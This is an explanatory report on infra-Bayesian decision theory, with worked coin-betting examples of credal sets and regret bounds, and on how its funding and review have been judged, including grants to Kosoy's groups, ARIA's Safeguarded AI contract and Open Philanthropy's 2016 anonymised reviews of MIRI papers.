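# How Funders, Reviewers and Academics Have Evaluated Infra-Bayesian Research

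## What infra-Bayesianism is and what an evaluator has to check

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe in full. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed the theory since 2020. It is the best-known part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to base AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want) on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Most of the theory appeared in long forum posts that very few people can follow from start to finish. Funders have had to decide whether to pay for the work, and researchers whether to build on it, often without being able to check the mathematics themselves.

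### Learners that cannot describe their world

An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen. As observations come in, the learner shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. If the true environment is on the list with any weight above zero, the setting is realizable, and theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities, at least for the course of action it actually follows. If the true environment is not on the list, the setting is non-realizable and those theorems do not apply.

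How much harm this does depends on the world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. If the flips alternate between heads and tails forever, the learner's forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. If the flips instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), then at the end of each long run the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, which will not come up at all in the next run. The learner also stays wrong for longer in each successive run.

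Kosoy argues that a real agent cannot escape non-realizability, because of its limited size and because of self-reference. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent and much else. An agent also cannot hold a perfect prediction of itself, as Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, because it might hear the prediction and do the opposite. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in games, where each of two players assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player faces a strategy outside the class it assumed.

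A commenter under Gelb's post doubted that size implies non-realizability, because a learner can sometimes tell two functions apart without being able to compute either. For example, one function might give the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another, and the other the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are intractable in general, but one query about a network of *n* points with every possible link tells them apart, since the first function gives *n* and the second gives 1. The respondent accepted the example but thought it mostly immaterial, because outside contrived cases nobody can write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right in practice, though the respondent argued only that it is plausible and did not prove it.

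### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism starts from an older idea, the credal set. This is a convex set of probability distributions that represents uncertainty no single distribution captures. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The formal definition also requires the set to be non-empty and to include its boundary. The term "credal set" comes from Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. The field that studies them is called imprecise probability.

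In the simplest case, an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, and has no reason to think any value in that range is more likely than another. This range is its credal set. The agent can bet on heads or tails, and a correct bet pays 1. It can also flip a second, fair coin to decide which bet to make.

| Choice | Value if the chance of heads is 0.4 | Value if it is 0.55 | Value if it is 0.7 | Worst case |
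|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bet on tails | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Let a fair coin decide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Here that option is to flip a fair coin, which wins with probability 0.5 whatever the bias. No other way of randomising does as well, because an agent that favours heads wins less than half the time if the chance of heads is 0.4, and so does one that favours tails if the chance is 0.7.

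An agent with a single distribution would instead bet on heads if it spread its belief evenly over the interval, since its overall chance of heads would be 0.55. Under any single distribution, a random choice between two bets is worth the average of the two, so it can never beat the better one. Under maximin it can, because the two bets do badly in different worlds and choosing at random hedges between them. But if the chance of heads is really 0.7, the maximin agent wins only half the time, while the single-distribution agent wins 70% of the time.

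The 0.5 also requires that nothing in the environment can see how the agent's fair coin lands. If an adversary saw the flip and then set the bias of the coin being bet on, the agent would win with probability 0.4 after one result and 0.3 after the other, an average of 0.35. It would do better to bet on heads without flipping. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post in which Appel (whose forum name is Diffractor) and Kosoy launched the theory, gives the agent no private source of randomness. It treats any random number generator as part of the environment, and the generator may be biased, insecure or missing. The agent can therefore rely on the 0.5 only if its hypothesis includes a fair coin that is independent of the one it is betting on.

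Credal sets are relevant to non-realizability because they can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an infinite string of bits and a hypothesis that every second bit is zero, which leaves the others unspecified. The matching credal set contains every distribution under which those bits are certain to be zero, including distributions far too complex for the agent to compute. Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over such a set. Kosoy answered that an average is itself one distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the remaining bits, and those predictions can be no more complex than the agent that computes them.

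So the agent needs only a hypothesis whose set of distributions contains the true one and is narrow enough to be useful. This is still an assumption, though a weaker one than realizability, which requires the exact truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. The set must be narrow because the set of all distributions always contains the truth, but an agent that believed nothing else would have no pattern to exploit.

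The theory's central object is the infradistribution, a generalisation of a credal set built to update consistently, so that new evidence does not lead the agent to abandon the plan it had judged best beforehand. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite version simple enough to program. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor λ, and a constant *b*. To value a plan, the agent calculates the plan's expected payoff under each member's distribution, multiplies it by that member's λ, adds its *b*, and keeps the lowest result. The scale factor sets the distribution's weight, and the constant records value from branches of events that observation has since ruled out. If every λ is 1 and every *b* is 0, the set is an ordinary set of distributions,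 like the interval in the coin example.

Kosoy prefers an equivalent description, in which an infradistribution is a rule that assigns values to payoffs and never values the average of two payoffs below the average of their separate values. In the coin example, the bets on heads and tails have worst-case values of 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.35, while an even mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5. Under a single distribution, the mixture's value would equal the average.

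### What the theorems measure

Most of the results that matter for an evaluation concern regret, which is how much reward a learner loses over a given number of rounds compared with a stated benchmark. A regret bound is a proved limit on that loss. If the bound grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10 times larger after a million rounds than after 10,000. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the learner has learned.

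The classical theory compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, and its bound covers only environments among the agent's hypotheses. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives an example to show how little this implies about other environments. An agent has one good action and one bad one, and its hypotheses all treat each observation as an independent random draw. Its policy is to play the bad action while the observations strictly alternate, then switch permanently to the good one when the pattern first breaks. Independent draws almost never alternate for long, so the policy has tiny regret on every hypothesis. If the observations always alternate, the agent always plays the bad action. Matolcsi concedes that the policy is contrived, but the classical guarantee does not exclude it.

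*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, extended regret to credal sets. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called "arms", like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In the version that Kosoy and Pathak study, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary picks the true hypothesis at the start and keeps it hidden. In each round the learner chooses an arm, the adversary chooses any distribution that the hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome and collects a reward. The benchmark *V* is the best worst-case value available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. Regret over *T* rounds is *T* times *V*, minus the learner's expected total reward.

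Two regret bounds can have the same form but guarantee quite different performance, because regret is measured against a benchmark. In the coin example, if the fair flip counts as a third arm and the true hypothesis is the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, *V* is 0.5. A learner that always chooses the fair flip then has zero regret, even if the chance of heads turns out to be 0.7 in every one of 1,000 rounds and a steady bet on heads would have won about 200 more of them. A stricter benchmark requires the list of hypotheses to include a narrower one that also fits, such as a chance between 0.65 and 0.7, for which *V* is 0.65. Kosoy and Pathak themselves note, in a comparison with a neighbouring line of work, that competing with a worst-case value is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

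### Who wrote the theory, and where

Kosoy came to the subject from industry. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) introduced her as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Filan said she had more than fifteen years of experience in software engineering and about seven in alignment research. She now has posts at the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa and at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a research group that also includes Appel.

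The founding posts appeared in August 2020 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much alignment research is first published. They were an introduction and two technical posts, one on the basic mathematics and one on decision theory. Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, described five months of joint work in which Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and filled out the proof sketches. Besides solving non-realizability, they wanted the theory to produce an agent that acts well when something in its environment predicts its choices. An example is Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. Kosoy regards such cases as another form of non-realizability, since an agent cannot fully model whatever is predicting it.

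In 2021, Kosoy and Appel posted a second long piece, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, with proofs in two companion posts. It extended the theory to agents that reason about which computations the physical universe runs, so that an agent can locate itself inside the world it describes. None of these posts went through refereeing, the expert review that journals and conferences require before accepting a paper. They have since written up narrower results, mainly on bandits, in academic papers.

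### Correctness, novelty and relevance

An evaluator of this work faces three questions, and a good answer to one is poor evidence about the others.

The narrowest question is whether the proofs are correct, and it is the only one with a definite answer. Checking them requires measure theory, topology and functional analysis, roughly the training of a doctoral student in pure mathematics. Diffractor and Vanessa warned in 2020 that the posts build new concepts on one another and "cannot be read in a single sitting", and they organised a group to read them together. adamShimi, who published an explainer on the forum in January 2021, found the sequence very dense and hard to understand fully. By one report, only three people fully understand it. A later note on the introduction recommends that newcomers read Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, partly because the introduction's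 notation is obsolete. Gelb's series is much easier, but it covers only credal sets for simplicity, so reading it is not enough to check the general theory. Checking the original posts would realistically take months. The bandit papers are easier to check. Kosoy and Pathak define their problem in a couple of pages, and a specialist in learning theory could start on the proofs the same day.

An evaluator has to compare Kosoy and Appel's results with other people's work to judge whether they are new and strong. Credal sets and maximin are decades old. Kosoy told Filan that she had not invented the framework from scratch, that she had read little of the imprecise-probability literature when the idea came to her, and that the main novelty was connecting it with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A reviewer must know both fields to test that claim, and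 few people do. Someone who does could probably reach a view in days if the papers state their theorems in terms the reviewer recognises.

An evaluator also has to check how strong a theorem is, because a correct and original theorem can still be weak. The bandit results are an example. Kosoy's thesis proved an upper limit on regret for certain natural classes of hypotheses, but did not show that a computer could run the learner in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak showed this for a special case, where regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. No learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes the stochastic linear bandit, for which the same limit was already known. They also show that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so efficient methods for them are unlikely to exist. An evaluator who knows the field can conclude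 that the bound is close to the best possible but applies to a narrow class of problems.

Relevance to AI safety is the hardest of the three to settle, and mathematical skill does not help much. Kosoy argued to Filan that anyone who wants to prove that an AI system will behave well has to deal with non-realizability, as does anyone who wants to understand agents that are part of their own environment or that improve themselves. Kosoy and Pathak call their own result a small step. The argument could fail even if every theorem holds. For example, advanced AI systems may not resemble the agents in the theory closely enough for its guarantees to carry over, or developers may find other routes to safety first. Judging relevance therefore depends on forecasts about AI and on a view of how theory influences engineering. An experienced researcher can form an opinion quickly, but it may take many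 years to find out whether it was right.

Six kinds of evidence are available, and most address only one or two of these questions. Grants show how much funders valued the work, based largely on its relevance and the people involved. Some funders have also commissioned expert reviews. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an early model for reviewing this type of research, collects internal and external reports on papers that predate infra-Bayesianism. A few outside mathematicians have spent months studying the posts and written up their findings, which are the closest reading on record by people other than the authors. Academic referees have judged correctness and novelty, but only for the results in the papers they reviewed. Citations, extensions and collaborations by academics give some idea of whether other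 researchers find the results useful. Finally, there are comments, votes and yearly retrospectives on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where the theory first appeared and where most of the public argument about it has taken place.

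## Who has funded the work, and how much

At least seven funders have paid for Kosoy and Appel's research since 2020. Their grants show that they thought the work was worth the money, but a funder can think that without checking any theorems or expecting the research to succeed. For example, a funder who values a working theory of safe AI at $100 million should be willing to pay $100,000 for anything that raises the chance of getting one by more than 0.1 percentage points.

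Some of the money went to Kosoy personally, and some went to ALTER (the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience), an Israeli non-profit that employs her and works mostly on AI policy. CORAL receives its money through Ashgro, an American charity that accepts grants and signs contracts for smaller projects. Kosoy writes in her LessWrong profile that her doctoral work at the Technion and her work for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same", so the money funds the same research whichever of them receives it.

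| Date | Funder | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for projects that may affect the far future | Kosoy | $100,000 |
| By 2021, and still around 2025 | MIRI | Kosoy | Not given |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants, a programme whose largest funder was the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn | ALTER, for Kosoy's agenda | $316,900 |
| From 2024 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency | Ashgro, with ALTER as subcontractor | Not given |
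| Around 2025 | Long-Term Future Fund | Kosoy | Not given |
| Around 2025 | A donor lottery | CORAL | Not given |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to Tallinn | CORAL | $140,000 |
| By mid-2026 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and ARIA; Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work | Kosoy and her team | Not given |

The three known sums add up to $556,900. Total funding is probably much higher, since CORAL has reported spending about $400,000 in a single year.

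### The first grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made its $100,000 grant three months after the founding posts appeared. It was the largest of ten grants in that application round, which totaled at most $355,000. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund, wrote in its *November 2020* (2020) that he was more excited about this grant than any other in the round, and that he thought the agenda addressed the core of the technical alignment problem.

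Habryka knew some of Kosoy's earlier work, on limiting how hard an AI system optimises and on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and admired her critiques of other researchers. But he had not fully understood her agenda and relied mainly on references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a few independent researchers. Almost all the referees thought the agenda worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising direction. Habryka did not mention infra-Bayesianism by name. The grant is therefore good evidence that alignment researchers respected Kosoy and her programme in 2020, but very weak evidence about the theory she had just published.

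The size of a grant is also a poor guide to how highly the fund rated an application. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes the next round, in which John Wentworth, another independent alignment researcher, received $35,000, although four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. A student starting a doctorate received $250,000 in the same round. Much of that difference probably reflects what the two projects cost.

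MIRI was also supporting Kosoy by early 2021, and it commented directly on infra-Bayesianism. A notice for an online discussion that spring, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, quotes MIRI as saying it was interested because the framework seemed applicable to a wide variety of problems, including non-realizability, decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about). That is a judgement of the theory's promise and leaves open whether it had solved any of these problems.

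ALTER (2024) reported in its mid-year update that MIRI was moving away from mathematical safety research, but Kosoy still listed MIRI as a funder around 2025.

Around the middle of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation with its own grant fund, gave Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 to spend three months summarising infra-Bayesianism. None of that money went to Kosoy or Appel, but the grant suggests that at least one funder besides those supporting them directly thought the posts were hard enough to read that a summary was worth paying for.

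### From ALTER to CORAL

ALTER took up Kosoy's agenda in 2022, when she advertised for a mathematician to work on it. By mid-2023, ALTER (2023) was also running a prize competition for work on the agenda. The largest grant with a known sum came later that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recorded $339,900 from Lightspeed Grants to ALTER, including a first instalment of $316,900, and gave the purpose only as general support. However, the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, which David Manheim of ALTER last edited in 2024, lists the $316,900 as money for learning-theoretic AI.

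The same entry credits ALTER with $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $320,000 from the Future Fund (most of which ALTER returned) and more than $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. These sums should not be added to the total for infra-Bayesianism, because ALTER also works on AI standards, biosecurity and a campaign to iodise Israel's table salt. For instance, the Long-Term Future Fund's $80,000 grant to Manheim in 2021 was for a study of how the risks from AI fit together.

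The mathematical work gradually moved out of ALTER. At the end of 2023, ALTER (2023) announced an independent American programme for mathematical and learning-theoretic alignment research, sponsored by Ashgro. The programme had hired the researcher Gergely Szucs, and it hired Appel in the first half of 2024. Its initials were also ALTER, and its full name on its fundraising page is the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*. CORAL is probably the same programme under a later name, because Appel works there and its money also passes through Ashgro.

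In its mid-2024 update, ALTER reported "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs" from the American programme, although it also mentioned a recent post by Szucs that used infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum physics. The 2023 grant had not quickly led to a series of papers, but half a year is a short time in which to expect new mathematics, so this is only weak evidence against the research.

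ALTER then applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. It had received a small speculation grant, an early payment that the fund makes before its full evaluation, but it got nothing in the main round. ALTER reported that the round had too many applicants for the money available. One evaluator said that Israel was not a priority country, and another said that organisations with several priorities were harder to assess. Neither comment concerned the mathematical research, which had by then largely separated from ALTER. This is the only refusal ALTER described in any detail. Funders rarely publish the applications they turn down, so the public record makes support for almost any project look more unanimous than it was.

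CORAL did better a year later, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for general support, including a $50,000 speculation grant (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Twelve evaluators in three groups had each estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation. The main group recommended $47,000 for CORAL, and a group that focused on freedom recommended $71,000. The remaining $22,000 came from averaging the estimates of all twelve evaluators.

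At least two evaluators must therefore have wanted CORAL to receive money, but the fund did not publish their reasons. Its process deliberately favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a recommendation does not represent the group's average opinion. The evaluators also could not have studied the theory closely, since one of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that the process leaves them very short of time.

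CORAL's grant was fairly small for that round. Of the 88 entries in the announcement, 61 were for larger amounts. The average was about $390,000 and the median about $240,000. Some of the money went to individual alignment researchers, including $258,000 for Wentworth's research and $202,000 for James Payor's. MIRI received about $1.6 million.

Several of these funders also depended on one another, so counting each as a separate endorsement would overstate how many people judged the research independently. Tallinn was the largest funder of both the Lightspeed round and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 round, which gave $564,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had consulted researchers at MIRI before its 2020 grant to Kosoy, and MIRI was supporting her a few months later.

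### ARIA's contract

ARIA came to the work from outside this network. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, aims to use AI agents to model critical systems and verify that the software controlling them is safe. An agent would supply the controlling software with a proof certificate showing that the software meets a stated safety requirement within a mathematical model of the world. A computer can check this certificate efficiently.

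In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA describes its theory call, which asked for languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write these models, requirements and certificates. The languages had to give each expression a precise mathematical meaning, be practical for computers to use, and allow small revisions, much as programmers update code without rewriting all of it. ARIA wanted the theory projects to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

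The call suited infra-Bayesianism because ARIA wanted new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty and counted imprecise probability among the relevant fields. It also wanted models that over-approximate reality, meaning they allow for everything the real system might do and possibly more. Any guarantee that holds throughout such a model also holds for the real system. Credal sets work the same way. If the set contains the true distribution, a plan's true expected value is at least its worst-case value over the set.

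ARIA chose 22 theory projects, including Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", from applications by teams and individuals. Most of the others came from universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London, and many of their leaders were specialists in logic, probability or software verification. ARIA did not rank the projects or explain why it chose each one. Still, selection by ARIA is better evidence of technical credibility than the 2020 grant, because the programme needed usable mathematics and ARIA had many academic proposals to choose from. It does not establish that the theorems behind the project are correct, because ARIA was choosing among plans for future research.

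The contract also involved more supervision than a typical charitable grant. At the end of 2024, ALTER described Kosoy as the principal investigator, leading a US-based team, and said that she and Manheim would attend ARIA's quarterly research update and review meeting in February. An agency that meets its researchers every quarter can notice when a project stalls, even if nobody there works through the proofs.

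A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* marks the project as closed, along with six of the other 21. A project's merit can't be judged from this label alone. Another closed project, which Ohad Kammar leads at Edinburgh, is on the "core representation underlying safeguarded AI", which sounds central to the whole programme. Some projects may have closed because their contracts ended. At the end of 2024, ALTER wrote that it did not know whether its contract income from ARIA and the research organisation RAND would continue beyond October 2025. ARIA also changed the programme, cancelling a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the machine-learning side.

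ARIA attached no closing statement to the label, so the clearest public output from the period is two papers that Kosoy announced in 2025, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* in April and *Ambiguous Online Learning* in June. Both papers are in learning theory, so they help an evaluator judge Kosoy's agenda but provide little evidence of how much the project contributed to the formal languages that ARIA had asked for.

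### A year's budget and an unanswered appeal

CORAL has also asked the public for money through Manifund, a website where donors can support projects directly. Kosoy's appeal there, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, sought funds to employ a third researcher for about a year. It raised $0 and drew no comments. The appeal is undated but most likely comes from 2025 or early 2026, because it names ARIA, whose contract began in 2024, among the past year's funders, but not AISI or Open Philanthropy, which were funding the work by mid-2026.

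The appeal's lack of donations is weak evidence against the research, because nobody gave a reason for declining and there is no way to tell how many potential donors saw the page. A donor might also have thought CORAL could find the money elsewhere, since Kosoy reported that it had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She named five sources: ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery managed by the charity Effective Ventures. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid her rather than CORAL.

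The EA Forum explains that in a donor lottery, several people pool their money and one of them wins the right to decide how to spend all of it. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. The winner has more reason than an ordinary small donor to research the options. But one person still makes the choice, and Kosoy did not name the winner or give the sum.

The $400,000 was for the learning-theoretic agenda as a whole, so not all of it paid for infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy described three areas of current work at CORAL. The first is how learning algorithms can exploit the way complicated patterns are built from simpler ones, the second is agents that reason about their own thinking, and the third is several agents that learn alongside one another. She mentioned infra-Bayesianism by name only in the third, where it might overcome the non-realizability that arises in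 games, though it may well contribute to the other two.

For a research group, $400,000 a year is a modest sum. If Kosoy and Appel were the only researchers that year, it comes to $200,000 each, including travel and administration. The total is much more than a typical grant to an individual. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 per grant (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). But the total is close to the average that the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone recommended per entry in 2025, and many of those organisations also had other funders. In early 2026, four Canadian alignment projects were reported to be receiving $165,000 each for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

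These comparisons suggest that funders have treated the agenda as a reasonable bet on a small team. None of the known sums would pay for a large institute devoted to it. The total has also been small enough that no funder has been obliged to pay for a full check of the mathematics, which could cost a noticeable fraction of a year's budget.

### Funding in 2026

The group's financial position had improved by mid-2026. ALTER (2026) reported that money from "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy would support Kosoy's work with CORAL, including her salary and research team, until about the end of 2027, but it gave no sums. This new support after the ARIA project closed is a further reason not to read the closure as a judgment of the research.

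The phrase "AISI / ARIA" probably refers to the Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI leads. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* names ARIA as one of the fund's partners. If so, CORAL passed the most selective review in its funding history. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the fund's first round and scored each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. It then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 of these, or fewer than 8% of the original applicants. UK AISI states that grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

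Such a result would mean that specialists had read a detailed plan and found it credible, which is more than Habryka could offer in 2020. But they would have been judging proposed work, with limited time to examine the earlier theory it depends on.

EA Funds has closed the Long-Term Future Fund, an earlier CORAL funder that gave Kosoy her 2020 grant, and replaced it with a new Transformative AI Fund (*The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another earlier CORAL funder, planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 round and announce its recommendations in the autumn.

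## How funders judge mathematics they cannot read

Few of the people who have decided on grants for Kosoy's research could check her theorems. A funder that can't check the mathematics can pay experts to do it, or rely on something easier to judge, such as the researcher's reputation. No funder is known to have published an expert review of infra-Bayesianism. The closest precedent is a review of MIRI's work that Open Philanthropy organised in 2016. It came four years before the founding posts on infra-Bayesianism, so it is evidence about how well such reviews work but not about the theory.

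### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It had found MIRI's mathematics especially hard to evaluate, partly because the work often fell outside any one academic field. MIRI sent five recent results that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute.

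One of the five papers was Kosoy's unpublished draft *Optimal Predictors*. Like three of the others, it dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too much computation to settle. For example, nobody can calculate the 10^100th digit of π, but a probability of about 1 in 10 that it is a 7 seems reasonable. The remaining paper was about computer systems that reason about their own reasoning.

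Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers assigned to each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", existed only as a presentation, so no outsider reviewed it.

The external reviewers assessed whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new, how hard it would be for someone else to derive them, and how much they added to the theory of reasoning with limited computing power. Open Philanthropy left questions about AI risk to its advisers, who judged how far each result advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much AI safety would benefit from more results of the same kind. The programme officer Daniel Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought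 the agenda mattered, and staff and advisers met for a full day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews, three for each of three papers, without the reviewers' names. It did not publish the reviews of Kosoy's draft, because the draft was unpublished.

| Paper | What it did | How hard to derive, according to external reviewers | Promise for AI safety, according to internal reviewers |
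|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Built software in which a logical system can reason about its own proofs | About 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately | "Fairly typical"; "less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Defined and constructed probabilities for mathematical statements that settle down as computing time grows | One gave no answer and one could not judge | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
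| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Gave a method for predicting outcomes that become known only after longer and longer delays | A couple of weeks for an expert; a day or two for a competent graduate student | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

Open Philanthropy summed up the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of the paper on HOL. Kosoy's draft received "very mixed reviews". The advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

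They also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has advanced so much since 2016 that this scenario now looks much more likely. Infra-Bayesianism is also a general theory of agents, so it faces a similar doubt.

The HOL paper shows that a reviewer can admire a paper's technical quality and still doubt its relevance. Its external reviewer called it an important milestone, and one internal reviewer thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew. But that internal reviewer was "really unexcited" about it as safety research, because they expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and rarely by proving theorems.

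### Experts who contradicted each other

The reviews of the paper on delays are the most useful for anyone considering a similar check, because the two external reviewers disagreed about basic facts. One thought it was the only paper to consider unbounded delays. The other listed about a dozen earlier works on learning with delayed feedback, and pointed out that a 2013 theorem already covered unbounded delays as long as they grew more slowly than time. Both reviewers presumably counted as experts, but if a funder had hired only one of them, its view of how new the setting was would have depended heavily on which one it chose.

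The reviewers also differed in what they found wrong with the proofs. The reviewer who knew the earlier literature identified several specific problems in a lemma on which the main theorem depended. One was that the proof applied a bound to a threshold that depended on the random outcome, though the bound holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. For example, the chance of getting at least 60 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is about 3%, but if the threshold is set afterward to the number of heads that came up, the chance of reaching it is 100%. The other external reviewer complained of "hand-waving" and questioned an argument about regret, but did not find this error. The internal reviewer called the technical quality reasonable.

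Only one of three capable readers found the gaps in the main proof of a fairly short paper. That reader suspected the proof could be repaired, and MIRI published clarifications soon afterwards. The infra-Bayesian posts are much longer and depend on one another, so a review of the same size could easily miss errors in them.

Both internal reviewers of the HOL paper said that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result because they had not understood it.

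### MIRI's reply and its predictions

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) and accepted much of the criticism. He agreed with nearly all of the review that said a student could derive the main results on delays in a day or two. He also conceded that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that neither paper was particularly compelling alone.

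MIRI's interest was in the relationship between the two papers. One gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical connections, so that claims known to exclude each other never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. The simplest versions of the two methods turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which Soares considered much more interesting. If he was right, reviewing the papers separately hid most of their value. Reviewing infra-Bayesian papers one at a time could have the same effect, because Kosoy and Appel mean their results to fit into a larger theory.

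Other disagreements were about what the mathematics was for. An external reviewer objected that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* was useless in practice because it took doubly exponential time. Soares answered that the existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so he saw an algorithm that a computer could run in principle as progress. He traced most of the dispute over relevance to two beliefs, neither of which could be settled by checking proofs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first.

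Before the reviews began, the programme officer Nick Beckstead asked Soares to predict the external reviewers' opinions. These were Soares's probabilities, next to how the reviews turned out.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |
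| *Optimal Predictors* (Kosoy) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

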